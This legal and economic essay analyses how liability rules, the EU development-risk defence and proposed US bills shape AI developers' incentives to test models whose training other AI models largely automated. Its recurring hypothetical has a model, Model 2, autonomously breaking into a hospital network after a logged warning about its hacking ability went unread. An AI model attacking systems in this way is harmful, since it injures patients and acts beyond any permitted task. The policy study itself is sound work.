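Suppose that releasing a model carries a 2% chance of causing $2 billion of harm, an expected loss of $40 million. An audit costing $10 million would remove 60% of that risk, leaving an expected loss of $16 million. The remaining risk comes from defects that no existing method can reveal. A $5 million research project could produce a new method that would halve the remaining expected loss to $8 million.

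The table gives the developer's expected costs in millions of dollars. It assumes that the developer can pay, that every victim files a claim, and that the law covers the whole loss. It also assumes that a careless developer pays only for the harm that proper care would have prevented.

| | No precautions | Audit | Audit and research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautions plus all harm, whoever pays | 40 | 26 | 23 |
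| Strict liability | 40 | 26 | 23 |
| Strict liability with the development-risk defence | 24 | 10 | 15 or more |
| Negligence, if the court expects only the audit | 24 | 10 | 15 |
| Negligence, if the court expects both | 32 | 18 | 15 |

The developer audits under every rule. Under full strict liability, it would pay $26 million with the audit ($10 million for the audit and $16 million for the remaining harm) and $40 million without it. With the defence, it would pay $10 million for the audit, or owe $24 million for discoverable defects if it didn't audit.

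The research project is worth doing because it would prevent $8 million of harm for $5 million, but the rules give the developer different incentives to do it. Under strict liability, the developer goes ahead because the project saves it $8 million in damages. With the defence, it already owes nothing for the remaining defects, so spending the $5 million would not reduce its liability.

The developer might lose more than the $5 million. Suppose that an older model, still in use, has the same hidden defects and an expected harm of $6 million. Nobody could discover those defects before the research, so the developer owed nothing for them. On the whole-period reading of the 2024 Directive, once the new method makes the defects discoverable, the developer has to pay for repairs or for the harm. This could raise the project's cost by as much as $6 million.

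### Where the example is too simple

A court would not separate audits from research so neatly. The EU defence fails if an existing test would have revealed the defect, even if nobody ran the test and whatever its cost. If the $5 million would pay for more runs of a known test, the developer is already liable for the defects those runs would find, so it has the full $8 million incentive to pay for them. The defence removes that incentive only for work that would make it possible to discover defects no existing test could find.

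Developers also cannot be sure which side of that line a defect is on. If the developer thinks there is a probability d that a court will reject its defence for the remaining defects, the project saves it d × $8 million. It should go ahead if

d × 8 > 5, or d > 62.5%.

A court that interprets the defence narrowly therefore gives developers more reason to do research, even in cases that never reach court.

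Strict liability also works less well when the law excludes some losses. EU product liability excludes companies' losses and pure economic loss, which could make up much of the damage from a cyberattack. If only half of the $2 billion counted, the research would cost the developer $5 million and save it $4 million, so the developer would skip it. The developer would still run the audit, which would save it $12 million.

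Safety research can also help rivals. Suppose a project would cost $12 million and prevent $8 million of harm from the developer's model and another $8 million from a competitor's. It would be worth doing, but neither company would pay for it alone. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar 1997), a survey of the economic literature, mentions a similar concern about dividing liability among companies, and a suggestion that the company best placed to do the research should bear all the liability. That would be unfair to a developer whose model had caused only part of the harm. The companies could instead share the cost of the project.

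### Negligence and the value of finding out

A court that knew all the figures in the example would find it careless to skip the research. Shavell doubts that courts can usually make this judgment, because they would have to estimate a project's cost, the value of success, and how likely success was when the company could have started. A company unsure of what a court will demand may do too much research. A company that expects the court never to learn of an opportunity may ignore it, and Shavell points out that starting an investigation can create evidence that the opportunity existed.

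If q is the probability that a court would find that the developer should have done the research, skipping it has an expected cost to the developer of q × $8 million. The developer therefore again does the research only if q exceeds 62.5%. For an unusual idea that only a few of its researchers have discussed, q is probably much lower.

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) examined the decision to learn about a danger separately from the decision to guard against it. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises the results. Strict liability leads companies to gather the right amount of information and take the right amount of care. Under negligence, the result depends on the details of the rule, including whether a court considers the decision to stay ignorant or only the precautions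 that followed. A related article by Kaplow and Shavell found that negligence can make companies gather too much information.

A negligence rule can lead to too little precaution or too much. Suppose that a control on a model costs $6 million and prevents all the harm the model might cause. The expected harm is $20 million if the model is dangerous and $1 million if it is fairly safe. The developer could find out which it is by running a test.

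If the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the average expected harm is

10% × $20 million + 90% × $1 million = $2.9 million.

A developer that doesn't know whether its model is dangerous would reasonably omit the $6 million control. With the test, it would install the control only when the model was dangerous, which would lower the average combined cost of controls and harm by $1.4 million, to $1.5 million. But if a court judges care only by what the developer knew, a developer that doesn't test owes nothing, while one that tests pays for the control one time in ten. Testing then raises the developer's own average cost by $0.6 million, so it is better off not testing. Courts can correct this by also considering what the developer should have known.

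If a model has a 50% chance of being dangerous, a developer that doesn't know whether it is must install the control every time to avoid being negligent. The test lets the developer omit the control half the time, which saves it $3 million on average. The benefit to society is only $2.5 million, because victims of the safer models bear an average of $0.5 million in harm. The developer would therefore pay up to $3 million for a test worth $2.5 million.

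In AI-automated research, too little investigation seems a greater danger than too much, because the developer controls most of the evidence about which tests it considered. But a developer that expects jurors to demand every conceivable test might spend heavily on reports that do little for safety.

### Judging a product in hindsight

Ben-Shahar's *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (1997) studies how incentives change when courts judge a product by what was learned later, as in the asbestos cases. In later work, he explains that hindsight can effectively turn a fault-based rule into strict liability.

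In the worked example, a California court that applied *Barker* could make the developer pay for the $16 million of harm from undiscoverable defects. Halving that harm would then save the developer $8 million, which would restore its reason to do the research.

Whether the developer responds to liability depends on how large it already believes the risk is. Ben-Shahar's survey explains that liability cannot influence a company that thinks the chance of an accident is zero. If the developer estimated the remaining risk at $4 million instead of $16 million, it would expect the research to save only $2 million and would not pay $5 million for it, no matter how strict the rule was.

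This is the best economic argument for the defence, especially because lawsuits have costs too. But a company can know that its work produces surprises without knowing what they will be. Ben-Shahar gives the example of handing a child a loaded gun, which creates many dangers that nobody could list in advance. Liability can still discourage it. AI developers have publicly warned about unexpected abilities in their models, so they can hardly assume that the chance of one is zero.

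Like the New Jersey court in *Beshada*, Ben-Shahar thinks companies look harder for dangers they have to pay for. He would replace the rule on unforeseeable harm with one on "expensive foreseeability", which would excuse a company only if a danger was too costly to anticipate. In the worked example, the developer would have no excuse, because the $5 million project was expected to prevent $8 million of harm. This rule is stricter than the EU defence when only a new method could reveal the danger, but more lenient when an existing test could reveal it at a cost far greater than the harm.

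Hindsight liability, which covers products that seemed safe at launch, can also keep safer products off the market. Ben-Shahar lists his article on the rule among studies showing this effect. For example, a developer might keep selling an old model with familiar weaknesses because it fears unknown claims over a new one, even if the new one is probably safer.

Boyd and Ingberman (1995), in *Should ‘State of the Art’ Safety Be a Defense Against Liability?*, find that the defense's effect on safety depends on whether courts judge the state of the art by technological progress or by customary practice. If matching other companies is enough, a developer has little reason to be the first to adopt a new test. If the developer has to match the best available technology, one company's improvement puts pressure on the rest.

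### Does liability discourage investigation?

Ramakrishnan worries that liability of any kind can make companies avoid learning about their products. A test may later help a claimant prove that the product caused an injury or that the company knew of the danger, and in the US such knowledge can lead to punitive damages. The problem is worse for AI because outsiders rely on developers to discover the risks. Regulators can also demand tests or reports from makers of drugs and cars, but he finds no comparable regime for AI.

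He doubts that strict liability would solve this. Proof that a company behaved badly would still raise what it has to pay, through punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Strict liability would also make evidence of causation more damaging, since a company could no longer avoid paying by showing that it had been careful.

He illustrates this with a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If customers use the model on the developer's servers, the developer's logs may show who used it for a cyberattack. If anyone can download it, victims may never find out which model the attacker used. The developer therefore has a reason to publish the weights, even though that is the riskier form of release. Negligence can offset this incentive because a jury may hold the choice against the developer, but strict liability has no similar offset.

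The worked example can be adapted to test this objection. Suppose that victims can trace only 80% of the remaining $16 million of harm to the model. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $12.8 million without the research. If the research halves the harm and tracing stays the same, it pays

$5 million + 80% × $8 million = $11.4 million,

so it goes ahead. But if the records of the research let victims trace all the harm, it pays $13 million and is slightly better off not doing the research. Strict liability therefore can discourage investigation, though in this example it takes a substantial change in what victims can prove.

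Under the development-risk defence, the developer would avoid the research even if victims could already trace every harm. Under negligence, the result depends on what is in the records. Evidence that the developer ignored a known danger would hurt its case, while a record of thorough tests and prompt repairs would help.

| Rule | Finding a danger in time to fix it | Evidence that the model caused harm | Evidence that staff knew of the danger |
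|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Reduces what the developer pays | Increases what it pays | Mainly affects punitive damages |
| Strict liability with the development-risk defence | Helps mainly if the danger was already discoverable | Increases what it pays if the defence fails | Defeats the defence |
| Negligence | Helps if a court would have expected the investigation | Matters if the developer was careless | Strong evidence of carelessness if it did not act |

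Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability is weaker in the Munich version of the hospital case, because German courts do not award punitive damages. Causation is still hard to prove, although the EU rules on disclosure and presumptions make this easier.

Another advantage of a negligence rule, according to Ramakrishnan, is that claimants have to find out what the company did wrong, and their lawyers may uncover internal warnings that interest regulators or damage the company's reputation. A claimant who can win without proving fault has less reason to look. Ramakrishnan does not think this justifies making injured people prove more than they otherwise would, and he points out that claimants often look for evidence of fault anyway because it can increase their damages.

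Insurance can make a company more reluctant to learn whether its activity is dangerous. Bajtelsmit and Thistle consider a company that can buy cover before it finds out. A test may help it choose better precautions, but a bad result would also raise its costs. A company that dislikes uncertainty may therefore prefer to buy insurance without taking the test, even if the test is free. This effect probably matters more for smaller AI developers, since the largest can afford a higher premium.

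### Acting on a warning after release

The same problem arises when a company learns of a danger in a product that people are already using. Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, begins with the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004 after a study linked it to heart attacks and strokes. In his model, the company should withdraw a product if

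V < q × π × H,

where V is the value of continued use, q the chance that the product is harmful, π the share of the harm among its users that it actually causes, and H the size of that harm.

But a company considering a recall also has to think about past customers, who will learn from it that the product may have injured them. Many who would never have sued then do. Ben-Shahar reports that Bayer faced no lawsuits over its cholesterol drug Baycol before the recall and nearly 15,000 within a year of it. He concludes that heavy liability can make companies recall products too late and do too little research after the sale, and that reducing liability somewhat would make consumers safer.

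In the hospital case, suppose someone had read the log entry in May. Restricting Model 2 would have avoided $10 million of expected liability, but announcing the danger would have led victims of earlier, unexplained intrusions to claim $12 million. A developer that considered only money would not have announced the danger.

The developer could still have restricted the model. Merck could not make Vioxx safer without telling patients to stop taking it, but a developer can quickly change a model on its own servers and call the change routine maintenance. Ben-Shahar's argument therefore applies better to public warnings than to repairs. It is less convincing as a reason to reduce liability for a developer that neither warned the public nor repaired the model.

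His model also assumes that a court cannot verify what the company learned before the recall. AI agents' logs may record what a developer learned and when, which would make silence riskier for as long as the developer keeps them. His model better fits a developer that deletes its logs every month.

### Choosing how much research to automate

A developer also has to decide how much of its research to give to AI. Economists distinguish the care a person takes in an activity from how much of it they do. Ramakrishnan describes a truck driver who takes a longer route to the shops because it is prettier. The extra distance puts more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury find the driver careless for that reason. Under strict liability, the driver would have to count the added risk as a cost of the trip.

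Suppose a developer could save $6 million by letting Model 1 approve most of Model 2's training without human review, but this would add $9 million of expected harm from defects that no available test could find. Under strict liability, the developer keeps the reviewers, because dropping them would save $6 million but add $9 million in expected liability. Under the development-risk defence, the developer isn't liable for these defects, so it can drop the reviewers and save $6 million while the victims bear the $9 million. The defence gives the developer a reason to choose research methods whose dangers are hard to discover.

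Under negligence, the outcome depends on whether a court examines the company's choice. Ramakrishnan, who thinks that releasing a risky model can itself be careless, doubts that jurors will draw the economists' distinction. He is probably right about the reviewers, since jurors can easily ask why nobody checked Model 1's work. They are less likely to decide that a company should have automated 40% of its research instead of 60%.

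Strict liability can also deter automation that would do more good than harm. If the same change brought $5 million of benefits to people who did not pay the developer, such as patients helped by a medical discovery, the total benefit would be $11 million against $9 million of harm. The developer would still reject the change, because it would receive only $6 million of the benefit.

Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, argues that strict liability need not inhibit innovation, because a model whose social value exceeds its social cost should be profitable to build even if the developer pays for the harm. That holds only if the developer can charge for enough of the value. His stronger argument is that strict liability gives developers a reason to look for better safety methods than those a statute or court already requires, instead of asking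 "what boxes they have to check".

Automation also makes safety research cheaper. If agents could do the $5 million project for $1 million, a developer facing negligence claims would go ahead if it saw more than a 12.5% chance that a court would expect it to have done the project, down from 62.5%. Cheaper research makes no difference to a developer that is sure its development-risk defence will succeed, because the project still saves it nothing.

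How courts treat a developer's logs affects how many people it employs to read them. If courts excuse the developer for entries that nobody read, each extra reader increases the risk that it will learn something that could make it liable. If courts treat searchable logs as information the developer could have known, it is responsible for the entries whether or not anyone reads them, so it has more reason to search them.

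A developer might also respond to strict liability for released products by delaying release and using a model internally for longer. Outside the EU, a claimant injured during internal use will usually have to prove negligence. Strict liability could therefore shift some of the risk to internal use, where outsiders see less of it.

### Evidence on liability and innovation

Opponents of strict liability often predict that it will stop companies from developing useful products. No study has measured how the development-risk defence affects AI research, so the evidence comes from other industries.

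In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Viscusi and Moore compared American manufacturers' liability costs with their research spending and new product introductions. Higher liability costs were associated with more research at low and moderate cost levels, but with less at very high levels. For the average company in the sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which is consistent with companies redesigning products to make them safer.

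This finding suggests that some liability can encourage AI developers to look for safer designs, while very large potential liability could make them give up useful projects. It does not establish the level at which the effect would reverse for AI. The companies studied made physical goods in the early 1980s, and most had years of claims from which insurers could estimate costs. An AI developer could face a single enormous loss, with almost no claims history from which to estimate it. The study also compared amounts of liability, not legal rules, and more research does not necessarily mean more safety research.

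*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) studies a sudden increase in liability risk for companies that supplied materials for medical implants. Vitek, a small company, made jaw implants that contained DuPont's Teflon. When the implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt and patients sued DuPont, which had earned only a few cents from each implant. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

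Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after this change. Implant patents fell by about 36% relative to the others. The suppliers' own patents on polymers did not fall significantly. This comparison is better evidence of causation than a simple correlation, because a decline in ideas for implants did not cause the increase in suppliers' risk.

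A company that sells a general research model to a developer may resemble DuPont if it earns little from a dangerous use and faces claims far larger than its revenue. It might refuse to let customers use the model to train successors or to work on medical systems. The developer of Model 2 has less in common with DuPont, because models are its main business and it cannot leave the market so easily. It also controls the finished product, whereas DuPont supplied a raw material. The study therefore gives more reason for caution about holding suppliers liable than about holding developers liable for their own models.

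Some patients probably lost useful treatments, but the drop in patents does not show that patients were worse off overall, since some of the missing implants might have been dangerous. Congress evidently took the shortage seriously. In 1998 it passed a law that protects most suppliers of implant materials from liability claims.

In a 2004 study for the European Commission, *Analysis of the Economic Impact of the Development Risk Clause*, the Italian research institute Fondazione Rosselli concluded that the EU defence helps to balance innovation against consumers' interests. It also concluded that without the defence, companies in high-technology industries would struggle to buy reasonable insurance against unknown risks and would have to move money from research to insurance.

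The study relied mainly on economic reasoning and on the views of those affected, including manufacturers and insurers. It did not measure how much innovation changed in a country that removed the defence. Finland and Luxembourg had done so for all products, but both are small economies whose companies sell much of their output abroad, so a comparison would have been difficult. Izquierdo Grau reports that most participants in the consultation before the 2022 proposal also opposed abolishing the defence. This shows that the concern is widely shared, but manufacturers have an obvious reason to support a defence that benefits them.

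The study's point about insurance applies fairly well to AI, because insurers will struggle to price a danger that nobody has identified. Its conclusion about innovation applies less well, because it weighed the money that companies would divert from research, but in AI-automated research the defence may itself discourage safety research. The study also predates AI models that could do such research, so its estimate of what unknown risks would cost a manufacturer may be too high for a developer that can search for them cheaply.

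## Drafting a reform of the defences

The development-risk defence gives developers little reason to invent tests that would reveal hidden defects. A legislature could attach conditions to the defence, withdraw it for some products, give the state of the art less weight, or make developers strictly liable for catastrophes. In US states where the claimant must prove that a danger was knowable, legislatures have no separate defence to amend, so they would need to create presumptions or new claims to achieve the same reforms.

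### A defence with conditions

The narrowest reform keeps the defence but reserves it for developers that looked for dangers and kept records. A statute could read:

> A developer may plead that a defect was undiscoverable only if it proves that it:
>
> (a) tested the model, before release and after each major update, for the ability to cause serious harm and for any tendency to do so unprompted;
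>
> (b) searched its AI agents' logs at least every 30 days for reports of dangerous behaviour, and had a person review the most serious;
>
> (c) kept records of the model's lineage, tests and approvals for ten years after release; and
>
> (d) disclosed the relevant records to the claimant, subject to protection for trade secrets.

The developer of Model 2 did not test for the dangerous ability, so it would fail condition (a). If it also had no routine for searching the logs, it would fail (b). It would lose the defence in Munich if it failed either condition, and the court would not have to decide whether an unread log is accessible knowledge, or whether the defence covers the release date or the whole period of control. In California, an equivalent clause would require the court to presume that the risk was knowable, which would help the patients' warning claim.

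The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a July 2026 model bill for US states, contains wording that a legislature could borrow. Its list of tests includes adversarial testing by people with enough independence, time and access to find a model's weaknesses, and new tests after any material increase in capability. The bill would require developers to keep records for at least six years after deployment or release, and it lets a court draw an adverse inference if they cannot produce them.

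These record-keeping rules would need two changes to suit automated research. They cover test results, incident reports and logs of a model's behaviour, which would probably include Model 1's note about Model 2 but might not include Model 1's reasons for choosing a training method. The six-year retention period is also too short for the EU, where an injured person can sue up to ten years after release, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear.

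Meeting the conditions only allows a developer to plead the defence. The developer must still prove that no available test would have revealed the defect, so it has a reason not to stop at the listed tests, which may soon go out of date. However, a developer could lose the defence over one missed search that would have found nothing. A legislature could let the developer prove that the lapse made no difference, although that would bring back some of the argument about what a search would have shown.

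Even a well-drafted condition would not encourage developers to invent new tests, because developers that met every condition would still not be liable for defects that no existing method could find.

Article 3 of the 2024 Directive also prevents EU countries from adding such conditions on their own, except where the Directive allows it. Article 18 permits a country to withdraw the defence for a category of products. A country could arguably withdraw it only from companies that fail to test or keep records, since this interferes less with the common rules than withdrawing it for the whole category.

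### Withdrawing the defence for one category of product

Under Article 18(2) of the European Union's 2024 Directive, a country may make companies liable even if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect. A new measure must meet three conditions:

- It applies only to specific categories of products.
- A public interest objective justifies it.
- It is proportionate, meaning that it is suitable for achieving the objective and goes no further than necessary.

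The country must send the text to the Commission and explain how it meets these conditions. It must then wait six months before applying the measure, unless the Commission gives its opinion sooner. The opinion is not binding, but the Commission could still take the country to the European Court of Justice.

The 2024 Directive makes it easier for member states to keep existing exclusions of the development risk defence than to introduce new ones. Under the 1985 Directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence for all products. Spain excluded it for medicines and food, Hungary for medicines, and France for products derived from the human body, such as blood. Germany has a separate strict liability regime for medicines that predates the 1985 Directive, and the 2024 Directive leaves such regimes in place.

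A country that already excludes the development-risk defence can keep its exclusion under Article 18(1) if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A country that misses the deadline would presumably have to use the procedure for new measures, which does not allow it to exclude the defence for all products. If Finland keeps its exclusion and the hospital is in Helsinki, the developer of Model 2 will not have the defence. The narrower exclusions in Spain, Hungary and France would not help patients injured by an AI model.

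A new German measure could read:

> The developer of a general-purpose AI model is liable for a defect even if nobody could have discovered it, where another AI model did a substantial part of the work on its design, training data, training or testing.

This category depends on how a company made the product, whereas the existing national exclusions depend on what the product is. Article 18 does not rule out such a category, but it would invite disputes. By Anthropic's ratings, Claude at least collaborated on most of the company's research but led only about a quarter of it, so a lot would depend on the meaning of "substantial". Because the developer holds the evidence, the law should require it to prove that people did most of the work.

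The AI Act's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk would be easier to apply. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). But the category would also cover large models designed mainly by people, and could miss a small model designed by another AI.

A German law is unlikely to take effect in time for the hospital case. If Germany notified the Commission on 4 January 2027 and the Commission gave no early opinion, the law could not apply before 4 July, three days after the attack. The law would also have to specify whether it covered models already on the market.

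Proportionality may be the hardest condition to meet. Protecting hospitals is plainly in the public interest, but a developer would argue that a conditional defence would protect them nearly as well. The government could answer that only withdrawing the defence entirely gives developers a reason to find new ways of detecting defects. That argument would have to rest on economic reasoning, because nobody has measured the defence's effect on AI research.

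Developers would also object that different rules in each country divide the single market, and warn that they might release models later in countries with stricter rules. The objection is not very persuasive, because countries have differed on this defence for 40 years. The warning is more serious for a small country, because a developer can do without its customers for a few months.

Changing the rule for the whole EU would avoid both problems but would take longer. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member of the European Parliament, discussed the case for new EU liability rules with Jahangir in October 2026. The Commission does not have to evaluate the 2024 Directive until December 2030.

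### Making the state of the art relevant but not decisive

The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill keeps the state-of-the-art argument. It also keeps the usual claims for manufacturing, design and warning defects, and adds factors for courts to consider. Under section 7(a), courts judge those factors by the state of the art when the developer acted. But a court could still find a model defective if it fell short of the practices the bill sets out on human control, safety protocols and testing, even if the developer had kept up with the state of the art.

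The bill would help the California patients on several questions that existing law leaves open. A frontier model would be a product even when its developer supplies it as a service. Under section 4, it would be no defence that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. Because the state of the art depends on the date of the conduct, a court could judge the developer's failure to restrict Model 2 in June by what people knew in June.

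The section on human control, which may matter most, requires a court to consider whether a person had a genuine capacity to understand, direct and countermand the model, and whether that person could have prevented the harm. A stop button does not by itself protect the developer from liability if nobody could realistically press it in time. If Model 2 entered the hospital's network within minutes while the customer's staff received only a daily summary, jurors could find the model defective without deciding whether anyone could have foreseen an attack on a hospital.

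Foreseeability still matters under the bill. A warning claim requires that the developer "knew or should have known" of the risk, and adversarial testing must look for "foreseeable failure modes". But the developer's risk management must also cover "emergent capabilities", abilities that appear without anyone designing them. A developer with no process for finding such abilities could hardly defend itself by arguing that it did not foresee one.

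In California, the bill could unintentionally help developers. *Barker* already lets jurors judge a design in hindsight, and a developer might argue that section 7(a) brings the state of the art back into a test that had largely excluded it. The patients could respond by citing section 9, which preserves every claim available under existing law. The California legislature would do better to state expressly that the new factors do not weaken *Barker*. The bill would help patients more in states that follow the *Restatement*'s test of foreseeable risks and alternative designs.

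Developers could fairly complain that they cannot tell in advance from a list of factors how much testing is enough. The bill requires testing that is "reasonable in scope, rigor, and independence", and jurors who have just heard about injured patients may always think of one more test. Supporters can reply that juries already weigh a design's risks against its benefits, and that a developer whose model meets the listed practices can still rely on the state of the art. That reply would be stronger if a public agency specified the minimum tests, because a developer could then check before release whether it had met them.

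### Strict liability for catastrophic harm

The broadest option is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, another model bill for state legislatures. It declares that developing, training and releasing frontier models are abnormally dangerous activities. It makes a developer strictly liable for all catastrophic harm its model causes, and the claimant does not have to prove a defect. As in the product liability bill, unexpected behaviour is not a defence.

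Harm is catastrophic if it meets any of four thresholds:

- 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of another asset whose loss would be debilitating for the state's security, economic stability, public health or safety;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

Deaths and injuries can come from a single event, or from all of one developer's models over twelve months.

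The attack on one hospital would probably not count as an attack on critical infrastructure. The bill uses the federal definition, which covers systems "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a debilitating effect on the country. Few individual hospitals fit that description. The wording about state public health is broader and might cover the only major trauma centre in a sparsely populated state, but probably not an ordinary hospital in California.

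The injury threshold could also leave patients waiting to learn whether they have a claim. Suppose that Model 2 injures 40 patients on 1 July and similar attacks injure others. None of them has a claim under the injury threshold unless the total reaches 500 within a year, in which case presumably all of them do. The first 40 could not know in July whether that would happen, although a six-year limitation period, running from when they discovered or should have discovered their injuries, would give them time to find out.

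A smaller problem is that section 7 gives the right to sue to "any person suffering catastrophic harm", but no individual suffers 500 injuries. A court would probably allow claims by anyone injured in a catastrophe, but a legislature could easily say so in the text.

If the harm did reach a threshold, section 5(b) would help the February patients more than product liability would, because it does not require a sale. The developer might argue that the abnormally dangerous activity consists of development, training and release together, so that nothing before release counts. Replacing "and" with "or" would remove that argument.

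The bill covers only developers that have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 floating-point operations and that develop, maintain or control a frontier model. If automated research lets a new company build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, that company could escape liability. The product liability bill avoids this gap because it covers developers that meet either condition.

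#### Where foreseeability returns

The ARCH Act has a special rule for developers that publish a model's weights. They are liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from the model and anything derived from it, for five years after release. A developer could argue that this rule replaces full strict liability for published models. Claimants would say that it only extends liability to models that others derive from the original.

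If the developer is right, publishing the weights would restore the argument that nobody could have foreseen the harm. That would strengthen the incentive to publish weights, which already worries Ramakrishnan. The bill should state that the special rule applies in addition to the general one.

#### The case for such a broad rule

Opponents can argue that developers would have to pay for disasters that no precaution could have prevented, and might therefore abandon models that do more good than harm. They can also question the bill's finding that reasonable care cannot remove the danger, since a legislature does not make an activity dangerous by declaring it so.

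In its one-page case for the bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives. It adds that "victims can't prove what they can't see", because the evidence about design and training is inside the developers' laboratories. That is a good reason to help claimants, but disclosure rules and presumptions could also help them. A better reason for strict liability is that it rewards a developer for inventing a test nobody else has thought of.

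The high thresholds also address part of the objection, since they leave ordinary accidents to existing law. But they limit the new incentive to catastrophes. A developer that expected a hidden defect to injure dozens of people, but not hundreds, would gain nothing under this bill from finding it. A legislature could lower the thresholds or combine the bill with a reform of the ordinary defences.

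### Does the "chain of development" reach a model that only did research?

The ARCH Act holds every frontier developer in the "chain of development" strictly liable. The chain consists of developers whose work on "the model or any predecessor model" contributed to the capabilities or configuration that caused the harm. Each is liable for the whole loss and can seek contributions from the others.

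In the basic hospital case, the chain from Model 1 to Model 2 matters little because one company made both models. It matters if a separate supplier made Model 1 and the developer of Model 2 paid to use it. Suppose that Model 1 designed Model 2's training but supplied no weights or training data.

The bill does not define "predecessor", so the patients would first argue that Model 1, which the supplier trained, counts as one because it came before Model 2 and shaped its abilities. They would add that the bill's examples of who belongs to the chain are not a complete list.

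The supplier would answer that a predecessor is an earlier version of the same model. The examples support this reading. They cover developers that built a base model from which the harmful model derives, carried out further training or "other capability enhancement", or released weights or other technical files. Model 1's work enhanced Model 2's capabilities, but the supplier did not direct it. Since the bill does not treat a model as a legal person, the natural conclusion is that the company running Model 1 carried out the enhancement.

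The patients' best reply relies on the exemptions. Companies that provide tools and components are exempt only if what they supply is not itself a "high-capability AI model" and does not direct or materially shape the harmful model's development. Model 1 fails both conditions. However, section 6 separately limits liability to developers in the chain, and failing to qualify for the exemption does not put the supplier in that chain. The bill also does not define "high-capability AI model", though the term seems to mean a frontier model.

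The supplier has the somewhat better argument on this wording. The result would change if Model 1 had written Model 2's training data. The bill mentions distillation (training one model on another's outputs), so a court could then treat Model 1 as a model from which Model 2 derived, even though the two shared no weights.

A legislature that wants to include suppliers of research models could add a definition:

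> "Predecessor model" includes a model that did a substantial part of the work on another model's design, training data, training or testing, whether or not it supplied weights or data.

With this wording, patients could recover all their damages from a supplier that had no say in how the developer used its model. Suppliers might stop selling models for AI research, much as DuPont stopped selling materials for implants. A compromise would include a supplier only if it helped direct the research, or knew of a dangerous tendency in its model and did not disclose it. Suppliers would then no longer be strictly liable, but patients would still have a strict liability claim against the company that built Model 2 and chose how closely to supervise its development.

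The product liability bill is worded differently but raises the same difficulty. Under the bill, each frontier developer that "contributed to the development" of a model is a manufacturer of that model. Renting out Model 1 could count as a contribution, but the bill's examples again concern base models, capability enhancement and released weights.

### Proposals in Congress

Both model bills depend on states being free to legislate, and members of Congress disagree about whether they should be. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. Other proposals would set a federal minimum and let states go further.

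Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Weil, the law professor who favours strict liability, answers that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

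Congress has passed none of the four proposals in the table. Any bill already introduced will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes first.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Could the developer still argue that the danger was unforeseeable? |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Introduced in September 2025 and sent to the Senate Judiciary Committee | Yes against claims of carelessness; probably not against the strict claim |
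| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Introduced in the Senate around 1 October 2026 | Yes, if it could not have known that its agent was able to hack |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Discussion draft, released on 7 October 2026 | Reasonable care would be no answer, but foreseeability might still limit which harms count |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Outline, released on 19 November 2026 | Depends on the bill's final wording |

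#### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would create a federal claim against developers of AI systems. To prove careless design, a claimant must show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced "foreseeable risks", unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. To prove a failure to warn, the claimant must show that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it given the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers facing either claim could still argue, almost as they can now, that the risk was unforeseeable.

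The Act also has a strict liability claim for products in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", under which the developer is liable even if it took all possible care. Foreseeability applies to how people use the product, not to the danger. The definition of "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", which would help the patients answer an argument that Model 2's ability to hack was never part of its design.

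The developer would probably argue that the foreseeable-risk test applies to every design claim, because the section that contains it also refers to products that are "unreasonably dangerous". The patients would point out that this section expressly refers only to the claim for careless design. Their reading is better, since otherwise the strict claim would add very little. Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence.

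The strict claim applies to a defect present at the time of sale or distribution, so the February patients would probably have to prove carelessness. The Act covers financial injury, and one heading refers to harm to a "business or consumer", but only government lawyers, individuals and classes of individuals may sue. A hospital company might therefore have no right to claim for a loss that the Act recognises.

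#### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which currently requires intent. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place against it.

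This test concerns the agent's ability to attack, not its tendency to attack without instructions. That would help the patients and the hospital, because the log entry of 1 May records that ability. The developer could no longer rely on a narrow description of the defect. It could still argue that nobody could have known of the ability at release, and that nobody at the company should have known of the log entry in May or June.

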